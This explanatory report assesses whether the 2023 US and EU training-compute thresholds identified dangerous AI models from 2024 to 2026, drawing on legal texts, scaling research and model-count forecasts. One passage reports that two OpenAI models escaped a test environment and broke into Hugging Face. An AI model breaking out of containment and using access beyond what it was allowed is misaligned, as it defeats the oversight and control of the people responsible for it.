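# Did the 2023 training-compute thresholds catch the dangerous AI models of 2024 to 2026?

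## What the 2023 thresholds said and what they were for

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that identifies AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The United States adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order. That December, European Union negotiators agreed on a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, and wrote it into the EU's AI Act. The US order required developers of models above its threshold to tell the government what they were building. The EU act also requires developers above its threshold to test their models for serious risks and reduce those risks. Both thresholds were meant to find, early and with little effort, the few models that might help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, and to leave the rest of the industry alone.

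In 2023, developers made models more capable mainly by using more training compute, so a compute threshold seemed likely to identify most of the dangerous ones. Since then, developers have found other ways to improve models. They use reinforcement learning to reward a model for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning, let finished models compute for longer on each question, train small models on the outputs of strong ones (distillation), and use algorithms that get more out of each operation. These methods need not add much to the training total. Judging the thresholds therefore requires knowing which models turned out to be dangerous from 2024 to 2026 and whether they were above or below the thresholds. The answer depends a good deal on legal details, especially what each law counts as training and what happens to a model that crosses its threshold.

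### How to count training compute

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters to make the model slightly better at predicting the next token. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic involved, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations across all stages of training.

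This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, an A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in total.

For most language models a short formula gets close enough to the total:

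C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula as one of two standard methods. The other uses hardware figures, multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved.

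Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. It would take about 200,000 A100s a week at full utilisation, or about 400,000 at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked examples.

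The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter in every prediction. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and estimators then count only the active ones. The formula also leaves out whatever the developer does after pretraining. For most closed models, P and D are secret, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The Commission asks developers for a figure within 30% of the true value. An error of that size matters mainly for models close to a threshold.

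### The American line and its afterlife in the states

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary was to define the technical conditions that would identify such models. Until then, companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, which some models later crossed. Owners of a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its existence and location.

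A company above the threshold had to give the government three kinds of information: its current and planned training activities, who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The order named subjects of concern, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. It required only reporting, and nobody needed a licence to train or release a model. Heim and Koessler at one point describe the order as requiring companies to conduct red-teaming, but the wording of section 4.2 doesn't seem to support that. Until the government had written testing guidance, a company only had to describe whatever tests it had chosen to run.

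The federal threshold lasted less than fifteen months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, lists the order among the many that President Trump revoked on taking office in January 2025. Federal policy has since turned to benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, regardless of the compute used to train it. Executive Order 14409, from 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service.

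The executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations survived in state law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, nearly the same wording as the executive order's. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier-AI law and describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

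Between the revocation in January 2025 and the start of SB 53 in January 2026, no American law in force used the 10^26 threshold to make developers report on their models. Models from that year can still be compared with the threshold, but crossing it had no consequence for their developers in the United States.

### The European line

The AI Act works by presumption. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is awkward to establish for each new model. So the Act presumes it of any general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. (The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. That figure corresponds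 to a model with about a billion parameters, and it has nothing to do with the American line for biological models.)

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts, and to keep tracking it if the estimate is below the threshold.

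With the notice, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results or forecasts of them. In its guidelines, the Commission rules out the argument that mitigations have made the model safe. Mitigations may help the developer meet its duties, but they do not remove the model from the systemic-risk class. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. A better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so the developer of a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP may have a decent case once the leading models are far ahead.

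The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the top models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and training compute. A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

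Finally, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when developments such as better algorithms make that necessary. Pressure to do so began almost at once. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that mostly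 postponed other parts of the Act, came into force on 27 July, and the consolidated text of that date still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so for most of the period from 2024 to 2026 it could not punish developers above the European threshold for neglecting them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

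### Which training counts

In the past, estimates of training compute usually covered only pretraining. The executive order didn't specify which stages of training to count. The EU's AI Act went furthest in specifying them. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, covers all methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

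The guidelines apply this by counting all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges the parameters of several models, the compute used to train them counts too. By the same rule, the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning for reasoning should also count, though the annex on compute does not name them. Further training by the same developer after release adds to the same model's total, so a series of updates can put it over the threshold.

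The Commission also lists what developers may leave out:

- testing and red-teaming, which add nothing to what the model can do
- research experiments that only taught the staff something, including failed ones
- the making of synthetic data that anyone can download
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation

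According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

California's SB 53 has a similar but shorter provision, which counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of $100 million, and later amendments brought the text close to California's.

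| Law | Line | Training that counts | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Stages unspecified | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act (duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026) | 10^25, rebuttable | All stages that add capability, with listed exceptions | Notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
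| California SB 53 (from January 2026) | 10^26 | Original run and the developer's later modifications | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Close to California's wording | Safety framework and incident reports |

Heim and Koessler thought that laws should count only pretraining compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining, and that developers fine-tune models too often to measure again each time. The later stages also used little compute, usually around 1% of the pretraining amount and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. This was a fair description in 2024, but it is in slight tension with another figure they cite, that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute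 would. If so, the later stages were already adding a lot of capability but little compute, and counting them made little difference to where a model stood relative to a threshold.

### Why compute, and why these two numbers

Regulators wanted a measure they could apply before a model existed. Capability tests need an existing model, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is released. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, and a cloud provider can in principle confirm it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model with the same methods. Outside confirmation may be difficult in practice. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies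 on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses the problem of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

These conveniences matter little unless compute tracks risk. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which describe how pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) falls smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data. This links compute to risk only if lower loss means the model can do more, and if some of its new abilities are harmful.

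*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes that the first of these steps is uneven. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Such jumps are a reason to examine every unusually large model closely, since its abilities may surprise its makers, but also a reason to doubt that danger begins at any particular round number.

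The models of 2023 explain the two thresholds better than any test of what models could do, since neither government derived its number from such a test. By the formula above, Llama 2 70B, Meta's best open-weight model of that year (one that anyone can download and run), took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates from public clues that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, about 5 × 10^25. The European threshold was therefore just below the training compute of the one or two strongest models in existence. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's compute, above every model then known, so it could only catch the next generation.

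Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, it would take a little over a year to get from GPT-4 to the American threshold of 10^26, and about 20 months to get there from the European threshold of 10^25. The European threshold arguably fit the frontier models of 2023, and the American one those of 2024 or 2025. Both were provisional. The executive order's figure applied only until the Commerce Department replaced it, and Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls the European figure an "initial threshold".

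### Captures, misses and false alarms

This report calls a model dangerous if its developer, a government evaluator or a documented incident showed that it could do serious harm or help someone do it. A dangerous model counts as a capture if it is above a threshold and a miss if it is below. A harmless model above a threshold is a false alarm.

Two rates follow:

- Capture rate = captures ÷ (captures + misses), the share of dangerous models that lie above the line.
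- Precision = captures ÷ (captures + false alarms), the share of models above the line that are dangerous.

Moving a threshold usually improves either its capture rate or its precision and worsens the other. Suppose there are ten dangerous models, and a threshold has twenty models above it, eight of them dangerous. Its capture rate is 80% and its precision is 40%. Raising the threshold until only five models remain above it, four of them dangerous, increases its precision to 80% but reduces its capture rate to 40%.

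Real counts have a bias that this invented example lacks. A model enters the record as dangerous only if somebody tested it or something went wrong, and companies and governments test the largest models hardest. Some dangerous small models will therefore never be identified, so a capture rate based on public evidence is probably too high. Measured precision can be too low, because some models that look like false alarms may not have had a serious test.

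How much error is tolerable depends on what the threshold triggers. Under the executive order, a false alarm meant some paperwork for a company, while a miss could leave the government unaware of a dangerous model. Poor precision is therefore acceptable in a reporting threshold, and the capture rate matters most. False alarms would matter more if crossing the threshold meant a ban, because each one would take a useful, harmless product away from everyone. None of the laws discussed here bans a model for crossing a threshold. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter, followed by closer tests, and not to determine on its own which safeguards a model finally needs. They would accept precautionary measures above the threshold as long as developers can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

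The European threshold imposes a burden somewhere between a reporting duty and a ban, since developers must pay for evaluations and security. It is also the only one of these thresholds that came with a remedy for both kinds of error in individual cases. Developers can rebut a false alarm, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the threshold missed. Rebuttal will probably work better than designation, because developers have every reason to contest false alarms but little reason to report a dangerous model below the threshold, so the Commission has to find such models some other way.

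## The view that the thresholds worked as a first filter

People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, who wrote probably the fullest defence, call it "only a very crude proxy for risk". They want to use it only to identify, easily and early, the models that need proper examination. On this view, a threshold can flag some harmless models and still work, but it fails if many dangerous models get past it and nothing else catches them.

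### Heim and Koessler's argument

Supporters of this view argue that compute correlates with a model's capability, and so with the harm it could do. They add that developers can calculate it early, outsiders can check it, and a high threshold exempts small developers, while better measures of danger are harder to apply in time. They conclude that regulators should use compute to select models and closer tests to decide which safeguards to require.

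The argument depends mostly on the claim that more training compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss makes it more capable, and greater capability lets it do more harm. Heim and Koessler admit that all three relationships are loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on several of these performance improved again as models grew further. The harm a capable model can do also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

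Heim and Koessler also saw that the link might weaken if pretraining came to matter less for what a finished model can do. They expected any such change to be gradual, but in 2025 Heim co-wrote a less confident account for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In that study, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) write that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and they point to reasoning models and synthetic data. They add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. One difference is that they now count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, not just pretraining.

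The premises about measurement are stronger. A developer who knows the compute figure early can, for example, protect a large model's parameters from theft during training. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls secret training very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

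Whether a threshold spares small developers depends on its level and how long it stays unchanged. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, on rather optimistic assumptions about price. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $7 million run of 2024 would cost a little over $3 million by late 2026, which many startups could afford. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed American cutoff of 10^25. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said it would burden smaller developers, since the leading models use about 100 times as much computation.

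Legislators seem to share the worry, because they keep adding a revenue test to the compute test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added one set at $100 million to the SB 53 bill to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. According to MINT Lab (2026), the initial threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan US House bill, covers providers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology and a system trained with more than $100 million of compute. Both texts still use compute as a screen, but they don't rely on it alone to protect small companies.

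Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests, risk estimates and "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would all track danger more closely if regulators could obtain them early. They would match the regulatory burden to the quality of the measure, so that a crude measure triggers only light, reversible duties. Some regulation already works this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and only then fully assesses the ecological risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million monthly users, even though some of them may be fairly harmless.

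### The legal case and the protection of smaller models

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also publishes, reaches much the same conclusion from a legal design perspective. It supports using a threshold to trigger further scrutiny, provided there is a way to update the number. Updates matter because algorithms improve, and the article cites estimates that this improvement is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If so, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold.

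The article also describes a use for compute where no threshold applies. A court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen a harm. This role is modest and comes after the damage, but it doesn't depend on the 2023 thresholds having been set at the right level.

LawAI was blunter in its April 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, writing that "any threshold will inevitably become obsolete" and asking for definitions that officials can change quickly. It still preferred thresholds based on compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, was also lukewarm, calling the compute threshold "sort of the best thing we have" in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

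In June 2026 Yo Shavit, a researcher on AI policy, defended compute limits on the grounds that they protect the smaller models below them from regulation, while Joshua Achiam held that compute was the wrong thing to measure. Without a limit, a law that applies to any model with dangerous capabilities obliges every developer to find out whether its model has them. Transformer had made this case in 2024, warning that such a law would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that nobody had reason to suspect. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford that.

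This argument is a good reply to anyone who would replace compute thresholds with capability tests for every model, but a weaker one to anyone who would select companies by revenue or research spending, since those tests also spare startups. A revenue test, though, would overlook a well-funded new laboratory with a powerful model and no customers yet.

### When a miss counts as a failure

If a threshold is only the first stage of a system, its misses have to be judged together with whatever comes after it. Let c be the capture rate and b the share of missed models that something else catches in time. Then

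share of dangerous models that escape = (1 − c) × (1 − b)

If the thresholds catch 80% of dangerous models and a second stage catches half of the rest, 10% go undetected. If the thresholds catch only 40%, the second stage has to catch about 83% of the rest to keep the total at 10%. A threshold that misses many dangerous models is therefore tolerable in principle, but only if the second stage catches most of the models it misses.

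Defenders of the thresholds suggest several candidates for the stage after the first filter. In the EU, the Commission can designate models individually, and it says in preliminary guidance that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, though it calls this clause "a bit of a fudge". Heim and Koessler point to rules on particular applications, liability for harm and criminal law, which all apply regardless of how much compute went into a model.

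The LawAI article also argues that if a dangerous ability appears first in the largest models, testing those models gives the world warning and some time to prepare defences before smaller models catch up. The thresholds would still miss a small model that had the same ability a year later, but people would already know to expect one.

Apart from the lead time, all of this requires somebody to notice the model. A regulator can't designate a model it has never heard of, and liability and criminal law mostly apply after the harm has happened. The American executive order had no procedure for designating individual models, so for a model below 10^26 the second stage was largely whatever tests its developer chose to run.

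### The European threshold in operation

The EU is the best place to check whether the two stages work together, but there is little evidence yet. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. So the office is using the category as a first filter to decide whom to question more closely.

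It is much harder to say which models are in the category. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, says that requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, neither that list nor any record of which models developers have notified seems to be public. Outsiders can apply the presumption with confidence only where a developer discloses enough, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B.

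There is also no public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, or of a developer rebutting the presumption. This is weak evidence that the threshold worked, because enforcement is only four months old and the Commission may be handling such cases in private. We would expect no designations if no dangerous model fell below 10^25, but also if some did and the Commission hadn't found them.

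One episode suggests that the Commission sees less than the thresholds' defenders hoped. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (高, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

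The law may be part of the problem. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is debatable whether the duties on testing and incident reports apply to a model still in internal testing. Developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold, but it isn't clear how that duty fits with the exclusion. If the exclusion takes precedence, the EU loses much of the advantage of a measure that is available before training starts.

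The EU's threshold itself has not changed. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on updating it, and Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision, but there is no public record of a draft delegated act as of early December 2026. Updating it is difficult partly because there are reasons to move it in either direction. Heim and Koessler give a reason to lower a threshold over time, which is that better algorithms make small training runs more dangerous. They also give reasons to raise it, since more developers, including smaller ones, will cross it and experience may show their models to be harmless. Still, both they and LawAI defended thresholds on the understanding that governments would keep them up to date, and the EU has not done so in three years.

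### The claim that the defence rests on

All the practical advantages of compute are worth little if many dangerous models sit below the line. The defence therefore depends on an empirical claim, and its supporters don't all need the same one. The weaker version is about timing:

- For each dangerous ability, the first model to have it was above the threshold.

The stronger version is about all dangerous models, whenever they appeared:

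- Nearly all of them were above the threshold, or something else caught them before they could do serious harm.

Transformer's article needs only the weaker claim, because it covers only the first appearance of a danger and deliberately leaves aside what happens when smaller models catch up. The weaker claim is enough to justify a warning system such as the American reporting rule. The European threshold requires something closer to the stronger claim, because it determines which developers must test their models and reduce the risks. Someone planning an attack doesn't need the first model with a given ability and could use a later one.

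Erben and colleagues recommend aiming thresholds at the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is a little worrying for the same reason. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its rank. If 30 models can help someone build a weapon, a filter set to the top 20 leaves out ten of them by design.

The weaker claim fails if even one dangerous ability appeared first in a model below the threshold. The stronger claim fails if the capture rate is low and the later checks don't make up for it. Both claims need to be tested separately for each threshold, since a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

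## The view that the thresholds caught harmless models

A threshold works poorly even as a first filter when nearly every model above it is harmless and regulators spend their time on the wrong models. Critics who think the thresholds triggered too early expected this, because governments chose both numbers without evidence that danger begins there and then left them unchanged while the industry grew.

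### Hooker's argument against fixed numbers

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, makes the fullest case for this view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She predicts that they will miss dangerous models as well as flag harmless ones, because both errors follow if compute is a bad guide to danger.

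The argument starts from the claim that the relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Developers can get a better model from the same computation by removing duplicate or low-quality text from the training data, teaching the model to follow instructions after pretraining, or switching to a better architecture (the arrangement of a model's parts). Hooker tracks the best small models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Their average score rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. A large model can therefore stay above a threshold long after much smaller models have become more capable.

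Most of these comparisons are between a newer small model and an older large one, so they are good evidence that methods improve but weak evidence that extra compute has stopped helping. They also measure size by parameter count, but a small model trained on a lot of text can take more compute than its size suggests.

Hooker also argues that to set a threshold on scientific grounds, a government would have to know how much compute it takes for a dangerous ability to appear, but scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Regulators also need forecasts years ahead, and small errors add up over that time.

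That leaves little support for the two thresholds. Hooker points out that none of the policies explains why it uses 10^25 or 10^26. Some risks, such as toxic output and leaks of memorised private data, do grow with model size, but they already grow in models far below either threshold. However, this doesn't show that the thresholds were too low, because if nobody knew where danger begins, it might begin below 10^25.

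Compute also ignores differences that matter for safety. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse harmful requests, both models get the same treatment. Models that serve many languages tend to need extra compute for each one, so a single threshold may burden them for reaching more people. (Hooker also complained that no policy specified how to count compute, a gap that the Commission's 2025 guidelines have largely closed for Europe.)

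Finally, Hooker argues that fixed limits suit quantities whose distribution hardly changes, such as birth weight. The distribution of training compute shifts every year, and a few models use far more than the rest. Hooker prefers a relative threshold, like the EU's poverty-risk line, which is set at 60% of median income and so rises with wages. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures.

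The number of models this covers depends on which ones regulators count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 88 notable new models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important) for 2025. Between 5 and 10% of those would be four to nine models. If regulators also counted every small model, which anyone can publish, the top 10% would include far more. A percentage threshold also guarantees false alarms in any year when no model is dangerous.

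### How many models the thresholds catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by 2028. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and worked as follows:

1. They projected the compute available for all AI work, growing about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in the historical data and the 3.4-fold growth in another forecast, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
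2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the historical pattern, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied inputs, such as the share of training compute that goes into the year's largest model. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

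| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New that year within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A threshold that moved with the largest training run would catch about 15 new models a year. Based on the differences between the medians, the fixed European threshold would catch about 22 new models in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. This increase is less alarming than the totals, which include old models that their developers may have withdrawn.

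Kumar and Manning checked their method against the true counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within the predicted ranges. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The forecasts also leave out models missing from the database, and include some that the EU won't regulate, such as models available only in China.

The latest list naming models above 10^25 seems to be Epoch AI's from mid-2025. It has 33 models, plus another 22 that Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule out. Two of the 33 exceed 10^26: Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The total of 33 is close to what Kumar and Manning's medians imply for mid-2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, but there seems to be no public count for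 late 2026 to compare with this projection.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. In mid-2025, that increase would have cut the number of models known to be above the threshold from 33 to two.

A relative threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's compute would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate exceed that. But under a relative threshold, one company's spending could determine which other models are examined. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's later Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A large, inefficient model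 like Grok 4 raises a relative threshold and may exempt smaller models that are equally capable.

Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. The absolute amount seems more relevant to weapons risk, since a model that can help with weapons can still do so after a rival trains a bigger one.

### The first models above 10^25

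GPT-4 (March 2023) and Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) were among the first models above the European threshold. No public evidence seems to link either to a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, so they are the best-known candidates for false alarms.

The case for harmlessness is somewhat stronger for Llama 3.1 405B than for GPT-4. OpenAI runs GPT-4 on its own servers, where it can filter requests and close accounts, so the absence of harm could reflect those controls rather than a lack of dangerous ability. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and train away its refusals, yet no such attack has come to light. But nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded copies, and a criminal who used one would have no reason to reveal it.

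Flagging GPT-4 in 2023 was reasonable given what was known then. It topped Epoch AI's index of model capability for roughly a year, and the longest lead since, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. It is harder to justify flagging comparable models in 2025. By Epoch's estimates, ten other models on its list took no more compute than GPT-4, including Mistral Large and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list also includes three video generators, although Kumar and Manning think it is unclear whether the AI Act would treat those as general-purpose models.

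Many of these positions are uncertain. Epoch inferred some from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model listed at 2 × 10^25 below the threshold. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate, just below the threshold. But Epoch listed the model at 10^25 because it outperforms Inflection-2, which used that much.

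### The biological threshold as a small test

Critics have a smaller example in the American order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it sixfold and that many others came within a factor of ten of it. Hooker judges that these models didn't clearly pose a different risk from earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low.

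This is only a comparison with earlier models, and no evaluation of xTrimoPGLM's potential for misuse seems to be public, so it would be fairer to call the model untested than harmless. There was also a good reason to set a separate threshold for biology models. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 and found none, so the general American threshold would have left out all of them, whatever they could do.

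Hooker argues more convincingly that developers could easily avoid the category. A company that kept biological sequences below half of its training data would face the 10^26 threshold instead. Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, can work with biological sequences although they weren't its main training data. The order could therefore catch a specialised protein model while missing a general one with some of the same abilities.

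### Sacks's objection to a federal threshold

The dispute about false alarms returned in autumn 2026, over an Anthropic-drafted federal bill with a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a 17 October post in which David Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes reports that on 30 November he added that well-funded laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. If so, a rule for the most advanced systems could help the companies that build them.

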